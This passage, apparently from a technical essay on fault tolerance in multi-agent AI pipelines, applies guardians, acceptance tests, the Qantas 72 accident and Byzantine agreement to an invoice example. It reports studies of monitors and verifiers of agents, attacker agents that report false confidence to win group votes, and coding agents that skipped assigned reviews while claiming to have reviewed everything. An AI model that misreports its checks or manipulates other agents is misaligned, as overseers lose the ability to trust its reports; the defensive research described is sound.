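CapLite would stop the payment of 48,000 euros only if the user's request said to pay 4,800. The payment would then fail because its amount would not match the one in the request, which the Reader never touched. If the amount appeared only on the invoice, CapLite would ask the user to confirm 48,000, and the outcome would depend on whether the user checked the original.

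## Checking messages at the boundary between regions

Both the wrong altitude and the 48,000 euros got through because the sender had permission to send them. Stopping such values requires a boundary check, which a message must pass before another region may use it. Every check compares the message with a reference, such as a clock, a fixed limit, a second calculation or a record from elsewhere. The choice of reference largely determines which errors the check can catch.

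### Guardians and self-checking pairs

A guardian, which cuts off a computer that transmits outside its time slot, needs only a clock and a schedule. It is particularly useful against messages that are almost on time. Kopetz gives the example of a car with an electronically controlled brake on each wheel. Each brake accepts messages within a slightly different window of time. If a faulty computer sends a command at the edge of these windows, the two left brakes might accept it while the two right brakes reject it, and the car would turn. A central guardian blocks the message before it reaches any of the brakes, and a missing message is easier to handle than a badly timed one.

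Kopetz reports rough results from experiments that deliberately caused faults in running computers. With no detector, the computer fell silent in about 50 failures for each one in which it did not. With a local guardian, the ratio was about 1,000 to 1, and with an independent central guardian, the computer fell silent in every failure the researchers observed. These ratios concern the timing of messages, not their content. A guardian would pass a wrong brake pressure that arrived in the right slot, just as a deadline in the invoice pipeline would pass a wrong amount.

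A self-checking pair examines content by comparing two calculations of the same output, as lockstep processors do. The Airbus A330 uses such pairs, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report on a 2008 accident. In each flight control computer, a command channel moves the control surfaces, such as the elevators on the tail, and a monitor channel calculates where they should be. If a surface's actual position differs from the monitor's result by too much for too long, the computer gives up control of that surface and another computer takes over.

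A pair like this can detect a fault in its own calculations but not a false input that both channels receive, because both will calculate the same wrong output from it.

### Range tests and acceptance tests

A range test compares a value with fixed limits. A plausibility test also uses information such as the previous value or a related measurement. For example, an altitude of 12,000 feet is within range for an airliner but implausible a tenth of a second after a reading of 9,000.

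The recovery block, from Randell's *System structure for software fault tolerance* (1975), goes further by building a check into the structure of a program. Randell wanted to handle errors caused by remaining design mistakes, particularly in system software, as well as occasional hardware malfunctions. This makes the recovery block more relevant to language models than a method that handles only hardware faults.

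*Backward error recovery*, a set of university lecture notes, describes the steps. Take a program that calculates a square root:

1. The system saves any variable that the program changes.
2. It runs the preferred method, called the primary.
3. It applies an acceptance test to the result. Here the test squares the result and checks that this gives back the original number.
4. If the test fails, the system restores the saved variables and runs an alternate method, then tests that result too.
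5. If no alternates remain, it reports an error.

The test doesn't require the right answer in advance. It is also much simpler than finding the root, so it is unlikely to contain the same mistake.

An engineer can test a square root with one line of code, but few tasks are so easy to check, and there is no comparable test for whether a summary of a contract is accurate. Avižienis points out that an acceptance test has to be specific to each service, whereas a program that compares several versions of an output can use the same procedure for any service.

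Even a sensible acceptance test can miss an agent's typical errors. Suppose the harness checks that the item amounts in the Reader's output add up to the total. The invoice lists two items at "3.000,0" and "1.800,0" euros and a total of "4.800,0". If the Reader misreads the number format throughout, it reports 30,000, 18,000 and 48,000. These amounts still add up, so the output passes. A test that compared the total with the purchase order would catch the error.

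A check also has to stop other components from using a value it has rejected. Hanmer (2006), in *Error Containment*, lists three options: mark the value as bad, correct it, or stop and report the error. Hanmer's example of a mark is NaN ("not a number"), which a computer stores as the result of an invalid calculation such as zero divided by zero. Later code can check for NaN and detect that the value is unusable. The harness could similarly replace a rejected amount with a marker that the payment tool rejects. Leaving the amount in the record with a warning beside it would be weaker, because a model could read the warning and use the number anyway.

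### Coverage and the escape rate

The coverage of a check is the share of actual errors that it catches. If an agent makes an error in a share *p* of its messages and the check has coverage *c*, the share of all messages that are wrong and still get through is

escape rate = *p*(1 − *c*).

Suppose the Reader gets 2 percent of amounts wrong. It confuses decimal marks, copies the amount without tax or takes the total from the wrong page, and the results often look like ordinary amounts. But the company tests its check by changing digits in correct amounts at random. The check catches 90 percent of these changes, which suggests an escape rate of 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.2 percent. If it catches only half of the Reader's real errors, the escape rate is 0.02 × 0.5, or 1 percent. For 10,000 invoices, that means 100 wrong amounts get past the check instead of 20.

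The company therefore has to measure coverage on errors the agent really makes. Wang and colleagues similarly recommend measuring how often a model that verifies another model's work accepts wrong outputs, because its overall accuracy can hide a high rate of such errors. A verifier that accepted everything from the Reader would be right 98 percent of the time but have a coverage of zero.

The same problem arises when a designer adds a second check, which helps only with errors that the first one missed. Suppose it also catches 90 percent of random errors, but only half of those the first check missed. The escape rate then falls from 0.2 to 0.1 percent, rather than to the 0.02 percent that the 90 percent figure would suggest. Checks that read the same inputs are likely to miss many of the same errors.

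### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when its nose suddenly dropped, throwing most of those not wearing seat belts against the ceiling. A second, milder drop followed less than three minutes later. The accident injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously.

The ATSB traced both drops to one of three units that supply the flight control computers with air data. Two minutes before the first drop, that unit began sending brief false values, or spikes, among correct ones. It had probably attached the label of one measurement to the value of another. The messages were well formed, and the unit marked the false air data as valid.

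One affected measurement was the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing loses lift, so the computers push the nose down. A single false reading should not have made them do this, because they compared the readings from all three units 25 times a second. If one unit's reading differed too much from the middle value for more than a second, the computers rejected that unit for the rest of the flight.

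For most measurements, the computers also used the middle value in their calculations. They treated the angle of attack differently because sensor 1 was on the left of the aircraft and sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. If the aircraft flew slightly sideways, the two right-hand sensors could agree on a wrong value and outvote the correct one. The designers therefore had the computers average the values from sensors 1 and 2. If either value differed too much from the middle value, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.

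When the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers accepted the next values from both sensors without comparing them with the third. The table, based on the manufacturer's simulation of the first drop, shows how two spikes from unit 1 could cause the computers to accept a wrong value this way.

| Time since the first spike began | Angle from unit 1 | Angle the computers used |
|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.3° | 2.3°, the average of units 1 and 2 |
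| 0 s | False high value | 2.3°, from memory |
| Within 1 s | Normal again | 2.3°, from memory |
| 1.2 s | 50.6° | About 26°, the average of 50.6° and 2.3° |
| After the second spike ended | Normal again | A value falling steadily back to normal |

The first spike was too short for the computers to reject the unit, and the second was present just as the comparison lapsed. For about 1.8 seconds the computers held the elevators in a nose-down position, and the captain's control stick had no effect.

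The other checks didn't help much either. Unit 1 tested whether its values were within range before the stage where the error arose, and the false angles were within the permitted range anyway. After the first drop, the monitor channel in the first flight control computer detected a discrepancy, but only because the two channels had read the sensors at slightly different times. Control of the elevators then passed to the second computer, which used the same method on the same data and commanded the second drop.

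The comparison of the three units worked very well in most situations, but it did not cover this pattern of repeated spikes. The same unit had sent spikes for about half an hour on a flight in 2006, with no reported effect on the aircraft's path. The 2008 accident was the only known case of such an effect in over 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft. The designers had not tested for repeated spikes because neither experience nor the unit's safety analysis had suggested they could occur.

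The ATSB lists several features that, in hindsight, could have prevented the accident or reduced its effect. The computers could have limited how fast each input could change, applied their own range tests, or compared the angle of attack with the aircraft's pitch. But every added check increases complexity and can introduce new mistakes, so designers need a reason to include it. The manufacturer later redesigned the method.

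Such a gap is a bigger problem in an agent pipeline. The aircraft's checks rarely had to handle the spikes, which occurred on only three known occasions in 128 million hours of operation. A Reader that misreads one invoice in a thousand would send errors to its checks every day, and any gap could let some through.

### Relying on the receiving agent

The simplest check in an agent pipeline is to rely on the receiving agent to spot bad values. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested how well this works when the values come from tools. Six models carried out 24 simulated tasks in areas such as travel booking, trading and file management, for a total of 1,920 runs. In most runs, the surrounding software interfered with one tool call. In some of these, the agent got an explicit error because the tool timed out, was missing or had a renamed parameter. In others, the tool returned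 a wrong value in the right format, such as a number off by 20 to 60 percent or a list with an item missing.

The agents flagged explicit errors in 91.3 percent of cases but wrong values in only 58.8 percent. They also reported a problem in 26.8 percent of cases where nothing was wrong. If they raised false alarms equally often when values were wrong, they detected only about 44 percent of the wrong values. Even taking the 58.8 percent at face value, an error rate of 2 percent would give an escape rate of about 0.8 percent.

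Kraishan also told one pair of models to check after every call whether the result was what they expected. They detected about as many wrong values with this instruction (59.6 percent) as without it (60.6 percent). In all three model families, versions that reason before answering flagged fewer problems than versions that do not. The average gap was 9.3 percentage points, but only one family showed a clear difference.

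These models, which included Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, were well behind the best available when the study appeared in October 2026, so newer ones may do better. Kraishan also used a language model to classify whether an agent's text flagged a problem. The classifications matched a human's in 86 percent of 92 cases. An agent that detected an error without mentioning it counted as having missed it.

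An agent can detect a fault from an explicit error message alone, but it can tell that a fuel level of 70 liters is wrong only if it knows the tank holds 50.

### Monitoring a run from outside

Software outside the agent can check whether a run has established the facts that justify an action. *Agents as Software* (2026) gives the example of a shop's agent that handles exchanges. Its exchange request can contain every required argument and still be invalid. The agent must first have established that the item arrived, that the replacement meets the customer's requirements and that the customer has confirmed the exchange. A runtime monitor keeps a list of the facts established so far and checks each proposed action against it. In the invoice pipeline, such a monitor could refuse a payment unless the run included a purchase order lookup, but it would not ensure that the Matcher interpreted the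 result correctly.

A workflow may need several monitors because its rules take different forms. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) shows that two monitors can jointly control the same workflow. The test used scripted actions instead of a language model, so it doesn't measure how many of an agent's errors the monitors would catch.

Sakib and Das (2026), in *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring*, instead let agents correct one another before the system settled on an answer. Two small models from 2024, Phi-3 and Gemma-2, answered multiple-choice questions separately. Each then read the other's reasoning and could change its answer. On 58 cybersecurity questions, Phi-3 corrected 20 wrong answers and changed one right answer to a wrong one, raising its accuracy from 60 to 93 percent. But on 98 networking questions, Gemma-2 corrected five answers and got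 six wrong that it had first answered correctly. A third model, which judged the combined answers, did slightly worse on networking than Gemma-2 alone.

A difference of one or two answers could easily be chance, but the counts show that a check that can change messages may spoil more correct ones than it fixes wrong ones. If the check fixes a share *f* of wrong messages and spoils a share *h* of correct ones, an initial error rate of *p* becomes *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*h*. On networking, Gemma-2 began with nine wrong answers out of 98, fixed five of them and spoiled six of the other 89, which left ten wrong. With the same shares, an initial error rate of 2 percent for the Reader would rise to about 7.5 percent, because nearly all the amounts were correct to begin with.

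A check that can only accept or reject a message may delay a correct payment, but it cannot change a correct amount to a wrong one.

### What 95 failed runs contained

Wang and colleagues (November 2026) looked within failed runs for evidence that could have exposed the error. Of the 95 runs whose first errors they had traced, 88 came from Magentic-One and CaptainAgent, two systems that answer research questions. In CaptainAgent, a manager assembles a team of agents for each task. The other seven runs came from a mix of systems. For each run, a language model read the entire log and filled in a 38-field form, citing the exact step for each event.

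The median error entered 18 percent of the way through the run, and errors typically went through several steps before the failure became visible. In 68 runs (72 percent), the log contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed. In 32 of these, that evidence was already there when the error entered.

The agents failed to use this contrary evidence in 88 percent of the runs where it existed. They acted on it in seven runs. In 41 runs an agent received it and never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on regardless. In one of those 19, a verifier noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

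The agent at fault or its orchestrator flagged a problem in 17 runs, a tool or verifier in nine, and another agent in three, for a total of 29. The agents responded to problems in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the false information, and four removed part of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the assumption that had caused the problem, so the same problem returned in a different form. In the invoice pipeline, the equivalent would be an Approver that queries a payment, asks for it again and still relies on the 48,000 in the record.

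The annotating model found incorrect verification in 44 runs, with five kinds of original error behind it. In 16 runs an agent had made a wrong decision, and in another 16 an agent had invented something. The rest involved garbled handoffs, misread observations and faulty task descriptions. A verifier would need to check sources to catch invented facts and would need the original task to catch garbled handoffs, so an instruction to "check the work" should also specify what to examine.

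### Comparing the checks

For each failed run, the annotating model also listed the controls that could have observed the error and acted on the affected information. Wang and colleagues call this ability "reach". The last column of the table gives the share of the 95 runs that each control reached. The other columns show how the controls apply to the invoice pipeline.

| Check | What it examines | Effect on the 48,000 euros | Reach |
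|---|---|---|---|
| Schema | Format and types | Passes it | Not rated |
| Judging model | The output and whatever evidence it receives | May catch it if it reads the invoice or purchase order | 74% |
| Task contract | Goals, limits and required evidence fixed at the start | Catches it if the contract requires a match with the order | 67% |
| Comparison with the environment | Whether outside records support a belief | Catches it if the order is the record | 43% |
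| Provenance | Whether a stored claim has a source | Passes it, because the invoice is a real source | 38% |
| Tests | Whether a result meets a condition that code can check | Depends on whether the test uses the order | 21% |
| Information-flow separation | Where data came from and what it may influence | Passes it unless policy bans all amounts from invoices | 4% |

Rules that stop a stalled run reached 40 percent of the errors, human review reached 33 percent, and rules on individual actions reached 32 percent. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because several controls could reach the same error.

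Information-flow separation guards against hidden instructions, but these runs were mostly attempts to answer ordinary questions, so its low figure doesn't mean it is a poor defense.

Provenance checks had only moderate reach, but they were the most direct remedy in 20 runs, more than any other control. They work best against fabrication, which was the original error in about a quarter of the runs. A rule that nothing enters shared memory without a source would have rejected the list of 93 contacts that o3 made up in the AI Village.

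The judge's 74 percent needs the most caution because reach is only an upper limit on coverage. A judge that could reach 74 percent of errors but recognized only 60 percent of those would cover about 44 percent. Wang and colleagues cite a collection of 2,518 annotated runs in which the best of six leading models located the first mistake in under a third of the runs. Locating the first mistake is harder than deciding that a result is wrong, so a judge might do better in practice. Wang and colleagues also stress that a judge adds most when it reads evidence the worker did not use. A judge that sees only the worker's account is likely to miss the same errors the worker missed.

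A judge may also do less checking than it reports. In another study that Wang and colleagues cite, coding agents skipped files they were told to review in 68 percent of runs. In 80 percent of those runs, they claimed to have reviewed everything or didn't disclose the gap. The harness can record which documents a judge opened, which is better evidence than the judge's statement.

No human checked the study's annotations, although in 59 percent of the 88 runs where humans had marked the decisive mistake, the annotated first error was within one step of it. The model also had the information that every run had failed, which a judge checking messages during a run would not have. Wang and colleagues did not rerun any task with a control in place, so the reach figures are judgements about what might have worked. Because the sample contains no successful runs, it cannot show how often each control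 would have stopped correct work.

False alarms matter even for the strongest check in the invoice pipeline, which is ordinary code that compares the invoice amount with the purchase order. Suppliers add delivery charges or bill two orders together, so the company has to allow some difference. If it allows 5 percent on an order for 4,800 euros, an invoice for 5,000 passes and one for 48,000 fails. A tighter limit would catch smaller misreadings but send more correct invoices to a person.

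Wang and colleagues warn that something can change between a check and the action that relies on it, as when a team tests one version of a program and releases the next. Even if the code checks the amount in the shared record, the Approver could write a different amount in its payment request. The code should therefore check the request itself, immediately before the payment tool sends the money.

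## Byzantine agreement and voting among language models

Many tasks have no purchase order or other outside record that a boundary check can compare a message with. For these tasks, a designer can give the same task to several replicas and vote on their outputs. Voting helps only if the healthy replicas work from the same information, and a faulty sender can prevent this by sending them different information. The Reader did this in the example where it sent the Matcher an amount of 4,800 euros and the Approver an amount of 48,000.

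*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this problem as a story about an army. The same researchers had published the central result in 1980 without the story. Lamport later explained that a good story attracts more attention to a problem. He also said that the generals were originally Albanian, and that this changed after a colleague pointed out that Albanians might read the paper.

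### Two conditions for agreement

A commanding general must send an order, such as attack or retreat, to several lieutenants. The generals communicate only by messenger. Some of them, perhaps including the commander, are traitors who may do anything they like. The loyal generals need a procedure that guarantees two conditions, which Lamport and colleagues call interactive consistency:

- **IC1.** All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
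- **IC2.** If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order the commander sent.

In a computer, the commander is the component, such as a sensor, that supplies a value. The lieutenants are the processors that use it, and "loyal" means free of faults. If several components supply values, each takes a turn as commander.

Lamport and colleagues also wanted to stop a few traitors from causing a bad plan, but they did not try to define a bad plan because they found it hard to do. Neither condition therefore requires the order to be a good one.

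### Why three participants cannot tolerate one traitor

Suppose a commander has two lieutenants. Lieutenant 1 receives the order to attack, but Lieutenant 2 reports having received an order to retreat. There are two possible explanations:

- The commander is loyal and ordered an attack, and Lieutenant 2 is lying. IC2 then requires Lieutenant 1 to attack.
- The commander is a traitor who sent two different orders, and Lieutenant 2 is telling the truth.

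Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so he must attack in both. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat if ordered to, whatever Lieutenant 1 reports. If the commander is the traitor, one loyal lieutenant attacks while the other retreats, which violates IC1.

Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments about such procedures are often wrong, and they refer readers to their 1980 paper for a rigorous proof. They then extend the result to larger groups. Suppose six generals had a procedure that withstood two traitors. Three generals could use it by each playing two of the six, because one traitor among the three would corrupt only two parts. But no procedure lets three generals withstand one traitor, so the procedure for six can't exist either. In general, withstanding *k* traitors takes at least 3*k* + 1 generals.

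### Four participants, step by step

Four generals can withstand one traitor among them by using Lamport and colleagues' oral-messages algorithm. A message is "oral" if its sender controls everything in it, as with ordinary messages between computers.

1. The commander sends an order to each of the three lieutenants.
2. Each lieutenant tells the other two which order arrived. A lieutenant who received nothing reports "retreat", the default.
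3. Each lieutenant now has three reports, including the order received directly, and follows the majority. Without a majority, the lieutenant retreats.

| Traitor | Orders sent to lieutenants 1, 2 and 3 | What each loyal lieutenant has after step 2 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 3, who tells the others "retreat" | Attack, attack, attack | Attack, attack, retreat | Attack |
| Commander | Attack, retreat, attack | Attack, retreat, attack | Attack |
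| Commander | Nothing, attack, retreat | Retreat, attack, retreat | Retreat |

If the commander is loyal, at least two of the three reports are correct. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and pass on what they received, so they have the same three reports and make the same decision.

Tolerating more traitors takes more rounds, in which the lieutenants also report what others told them. The number of messages grows quickly, from 9 with one traitor among four generals to 156 with two traitors among seven.

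In the invoice pipeline, the Reader could act as commander, with the Matcher, the Approver and an additional Auditor as lieutenants. Suppose an invoice is for 4,800, but the Reader sends 4,800 only to the Matcher and 48,000 to the other two. After the lieutenants exchange the amounts they received, each has one report of 4,800 and two of 48,000, so they all settle on 48,000. The company then pays ten times what it owes, even though the algorithm worked as intended.

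The exchange did show that the Reader had contradicted itself, which is a good reason to stop the payment. The harness should record such disagreements, because a majority vote alone hides them.

### What weaker assumptions cost

Four participants are needed because nothing is assumed about how a faulty one behaves. Kopetz lists a third case, between this one and the fail-silent case, which requires 2*k* + 1 regions. The last column of the table gives the usual reasoning for each number.

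| Assumption | Regions needed for *k* faults | For one fault | Why this is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty region falls silent | *k* + 1 | 2 | At least one region still works, and any output that arrives is correct |
| The regions are synchronized, and everyone sees the same wrong value | 2*k* + 1 | 3 | Correct outputs outnumber wrong ones in a vote |
| None | 3*k* + 1 | 4 | The regions can also agree on what a contradictory sender said |

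Accepting approximate agreement doesn't reduce the number of replicas needed. Lamport and colleagues considered lieutenants who only have to attack within ten minutes of one another, and showed that no procedure works if one of three generals is a traitor. Replicas that only need to agree on the gist of a message have the same problem if a faulty sender can send them different versions.

Signatures reduce the number of generals needed to tolerate a traitor. If nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter a signed order unnoticed, a lieutenant cannot misreport what a loyal commander said, and three generals are enough to tolerate one traitor. If the commander signs "attack" for one lieutenant and "retreat" for the other, the lieutenants can exchange the signed orders and prove the treachery. Since both now have the same pair of orders, they reach the same decision by applying a shared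 rule, such as retreating when orders conflict.

In an agent pipeline, the harness would hold the signing key and sign each message an agent sends. Lamport and colleagues add that a system must never sign the same message twice, because a faulty component could resend an old one with a valid signature. The Reader's signed message should therefore include the invoice number along with the amount. The signature would show that the Reader sent 48,000 for that invoice, but not that the supplier asked for that amount.

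A company that runs all its own agents can usually avoid the exchange. The orchestrator writes the Reader's amount into the record once and gives every agent the same version, so the Reader cannot give different agents different amounts. Everything then depends on the orchestrator and the record, which form a single region. Agents that belong to different companies may have no record they all trust, which makes signatures or a fourth participant more useful.

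### Contradiction without a lie

A component can cause a Byzantine fault even when it sends every receiver the same message. In Kopetz's example of a car, a faulty computer sent the same badly timed command to four brakes, and two accepted it while two rejected it. Kopetz calls this a slightly-out-of-specification failure. All four brakes were working correctly, because each accepted every message the specification required it to accept. Failures of this type have occurred in experiments on real hardware.

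NASA's *Test Stories* describes a case from space shuttle mission STS-124 in 2008, when a cracked diode weakened some of the bits in a signal to the shuttle's four main computers. Computer 4 had the least sensitive receiver and was the first to miss the weakened bits, so it disagreed with the other three. As the crack widened, computer 2 began to miss bits too. Eventually all four computers disagreed, although none was broken. A majority vote when only computer 4 disagreed would have rejected a working computer.

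Computers connected to the same wire can still disagree about the value they receive because, as Lamport and colleagues explain, some receivers can read a marginal signal as 0 and others as 1. Even a healthy source can cause disagreement if two processors read it while its value is changing.

*Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality* (Driscoll, Hall and colleagues, 2003) defines a Byzantine fault, for designers, as any fault that presents different symptoms to different observers. It also recounts a series of incidents that almost grounded a type of fly-by-wire airliner.

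Ambiguous text can have the same effect on agents. Suppose the Reader copies "4.800,0 EUR" from the invoice without converting it. The Matcher reads this as 4,800 and confirms that it matches the order, while the Approver reads the same text as 48,000 and pays that amount. Converting the amount to a number once, before the other agents use it, gives them all the same value, though it may be wrong.

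### Do the assumptions hold for language models?

The oral-messages algorithm assumes that every message from a loyal participant arrives unchanged, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that the receiver can detect a missing message. Ordinary software can meet these assumptions for agents, using deadlines to detect missing messages. However, a message's content can still mislead the model that reads it. The harness may correctly label a message as coming from the Reader, but if the message contains the words "the Auditor has approved this amount", the Approver might treat that claim as true.

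The algorithm also assumes that loyal participants follow it. A model given three amounts and told to use the majority value might instead pick the odd one out because it looks more plausible, so the harness should count the votes rather than leave that to the model.

Voting also requires correct replicas to produce the same output from the same input. Lamport and colleagues could take this for granted with processors that run the same program, but language models' outputs vary even under settings meant to prevent it. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this variation incidentally in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, when they put the same ten questions to the same mix of seven agents several times, with randomness set to zero and a fixed seed. Before the agents had exchanged any messages, the number of correct answers out of 70 ranged from 16 to 24. They attribute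 the variation to the model providers' services.

The limit on the number of traitors is harder to apply to language models. A processor is either broken or not, so engineers can estimate how many will break during a flight. But a Reader may handle a thousand invoices correctly and misread the next. The limit therefore has to apply to the number of replicas that misread the *same* invoice, and replicas with the same model may all misread it.

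Even if every assumption held, the replicas would agree only on what the sender sent. Lamport and colleagues note that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that their algorithm can only ensure that all processors use the same value. They recommend several separate input devices for important values. In the invoice pipeline, the purchase order can serve as a separate input.

### Six "malicious" agents out of seven

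Zheng and colleagues report that groups of seven language-model agents often reached the right answer even when six of the seven were malicious. The classical bound allows only two malicious participants among seven.

Zheng and colleagues gave the groups ten school arithmetic problems and ten questions that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as how best to choke an opponent in judo. A helpful answer to the second kind counts as correct. The agents answered, read their neighbors' answers and could then revise their own. The researchers repeated this with different networks. The table shows some of the results with six malicious agents.

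| Questions and network | Agents' answers correct before exchange | After exchange | Questions the group got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, all agents linked | 63% | 81% | 9 of 10 |
| Arithmetic, agents in a chain | 63% | 69% | 7 of 10 |
| Harmless questions, all agents linked | 27% | 74% | 8 of 10 |
| Harmless questions, all links through one malicious agent | 23% | 34% | 1 of 10 |

The "malicious" agents ran GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and weaker model than the seventh agent's GPT-4o-mini. They were not trying to mislead anyone, and the prompts listed in the paper instruct every agent to be a helpful assistant. Zheng and colleagues chose questions that the weaker model tended to get wrong, but it still got many right. When all agents were linked, 44 of the 70 initial answers to the arithmetic problems were correct. At most ten of those came from the stronger agent, so the "malicious"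 agents answered at least 34 of their 60 correctly.

The agents could also work out the answers themselves. An agent that receives an arithmetic problem can solve it, compare its solution with the others and recognize a mistake, whereas a lieutenant can learn whether the commander ordered an attack only from messages. The problem in effect serves as an independent reference, and the one-third bound applies when participants lack one.

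The theorem guarantees agreement whatever the traitors do, while the experiment measured how often groups were right when the weaker agents behaved in one particular way. The results are consistent with the theorem and show that capable agents can correct weaker ones on questions they can check.

### Confidence that an agent reports about itself

Zheng and colleagues then designed a method that gives confident agents more influence. Each agent adopts a neighbor's answer if the neighbor is more confident, and the group chooses the answer with the highest average confidence. The number of agents supporting an answer matters only in a tie, so one confident agent can outweigh six others.

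They measured confidence either by asking the agent for a number between 0 and 1 or by training a classifier to estimate, from a model's internal activations, whether its answer was correct. With all agents linked, groups using the self-reported number got nine of the ten arithmetic problems right but only three of the ten harmless questions. Groups using the classifier chose the right answer to every question in every network, even though only one answer in seven was correct before the exchange. However, the classifier needs the model's internal activations, which companies that sell access to their models rarely provide.

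If the number comes from the agent itself, an attacker can simply claim to be certain. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested this with agents that sent wrong answers and reported a confidence of 1.0. They compared Zheng and colleagues' method with one of their own, in which the receiver judges the answers:

1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1.
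2. It sends the answer to its neighbors.
3. It scores each neighbor's answer with its own model and ignores any confidence the neighbor reports.
4. Among the answers that score below its own, it discards up to *F* of the lowest, where *F* is the number of bad neighbors the designer wants to tolerate.
5. It writes a new answer using those that remain, and the process repeats.

Suppose *F* is 3 and an agent scores its own answer 0.8. Its six neighbors' answers score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The agent discards the three lowest-scoring answers and uses the other three to revise its own.

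Each group had seven agents, four of which ran a stronger model. In the first three rows of the table, two of the other three ran a weaker model and one was an attacker. In the last row, all three were attackers. The table shows the accuracy of the four strong agents before and after six rounds, with all agents linked.

| Test and strong model | With self-reported confidence | With the receiver's scores |
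|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH), GPT-4o-mini | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| Common sense, GPT-5 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| AIME 2025 mathematics, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT 2025 mathematics, GPT-5.6-sol | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

These results show how capable agents can agree on a wrong answer. In the AIME test, none of the honest agents ended with a correct answer. Presumably they had all adopted the lone attacker's answers, since no agent could claim a confidence above 1.0. That outcome would satisfy IC1, because the honest agents agreed. In the HMMT test, the strong agents could solve every problem alone, but after the exchange only a tenth of their answers were correct.

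The receiver's scores prevented most of this damage, but they did not always improve on a simple vote. Before the HMMT agents exchanged anything, four of the seven had the right answer to every problem, so a majority vote on their first answers would have been perfect. After six rounds of scoring and revision, the majority was right on 93 percent of problems. With seven agents and six rounds, the method also takes 91 model calls per problem instead of seven. It suits networks where no one is trusted by all the agents to count votes, but an invoice pipeline has an orchestrator that can count them.

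### Which agents should exchange messages

When agents filter out their neighbors' answers, an agent can be left with nothing to read, or the network can split into isolated groups. Lee and colleagues therefore require the network to be *r*-robust, meaning that for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with at least *r* neighbors outside that group. To tolerate *F* bad neighbors per agent, the network needs an *r* of at least *F* + 1.

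Seven agents that are all linked to one another meet this requirement for *F* = 3. Of any two separate groups of these agents, the smaller has at most three members, so each member has at least four neighbors outside the group. By contrast, two clusters of agents joined by a single link are only 1-robust. If the agents at the two ends of that link discard each other's answers, the clusters may settle on different answers.

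In an (*F* + 1)-robust network, every agent has at least *F* + 1 neighbors, so at least one answer survives the filter. Information from at least one agent can also still reach all the others. If a reliable agent has at most *F* bad neighbors, every answer it keeps scores at least as high as the worst-scoring answer from a reliable agent.

That guarantee concerns the scores, which come from the receiver's own model. If the model misreads "4.800,0" as 48,000, it may give another agent's 48,000 a high score and discard the correct 4,800. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent can keep its wrong answer this way. They also tested only one kind of attack, in which the attacker re-sent wrong answers prepared with a weak model. A more capable attacker might write persuasive arguments or send different answers to different neighbors.

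### Comparing answers in free text

Voting requires a way to tell whether two answers are the same. This is easy with plain numbers, such as the final answers that Zheng and colleagues' software extracts from solutions to arithmetic problems. It is harder if one agent writes "$5M" and another writes "5 million dollars", or if both describe the same contract clause in different words.

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, describe a system that votes on such answers. It splits a task into small actions, has several models carry out each action, and compares their answers as follows:

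1. An embedding model converts each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. The software groups answers whose vectors are similar. By default, it requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.85, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction.
3. It counts the answers in each group. If the largest group contains at least 60 percent of them, that group wins. Otherwise the system collects more answers, up to a limit.
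4. A language model reads the answers in the winning group and chooses the best one.

If the similarity threshold is too high, correct answers in different words count as different, and none may reach a majority. If it is too low, answers with very different consequences can end up in one group. For example, "Pay the supplier 4,800 euros" and "Pay the supplier 48,000 euros" differ by one digit, and "approve" and "do not approve" differ by two words. Such pairs may have similar vectors because their wording and subject matter are similar, so a designer should test the threshold on them.

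The last step adds another risk because a single model makes the final choice. If the winning group contains both 4,800 and 48,000, that model selects the amount, and no vote protects against its mistakes.

The invoice pipeline would be safer if its agents voted only on typed fields, such as the amount in cents, the currency and the invoice number. The harness can compare these exactly and ignore the agents' explanations. For numbers, it could also use the median, which Lamport and colleagues mention as an alternative to the majority. For example, the median of 4,800, 4,800 and 48,000 is 4,800. Decisions that cannot fit into fields, such as whether a contract clause is acceptable, are harder to vote on, and a human may have to settle disagreements.

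### Treating wrong answers as crashes

Patel and colleagues claim that their system makes only 3.4 errors per million actions, the manufacturing standard known as Six Sigma. It uses inexpensive models that each make an error in 5 percent of actions. They argue that model errors can count as crash faults, because models do not try to defeat the vote and their errors vary, so the system needs only 2*f* + 1 agents to tolerate *f* faulty ones.

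An agent that misreads an invoice casts a wrong vote, whereas a crashed agent casts none. The systems that need 2*f* + 1 servers for crash faults need them to keep a majority working, not to outvote wrong values. Any two majorities share at least one server, so they cannot make conflicting decisions.

The number 2*f* + 1 can still be right for this system because its software collects all the answers in one place, so no agent can send different answers to different voters. The correct answers form a majority if they match and no more than *f* of the 2*f* + 1 answers are wrong. This case is the middle row of the table based on Kopetz's slides.

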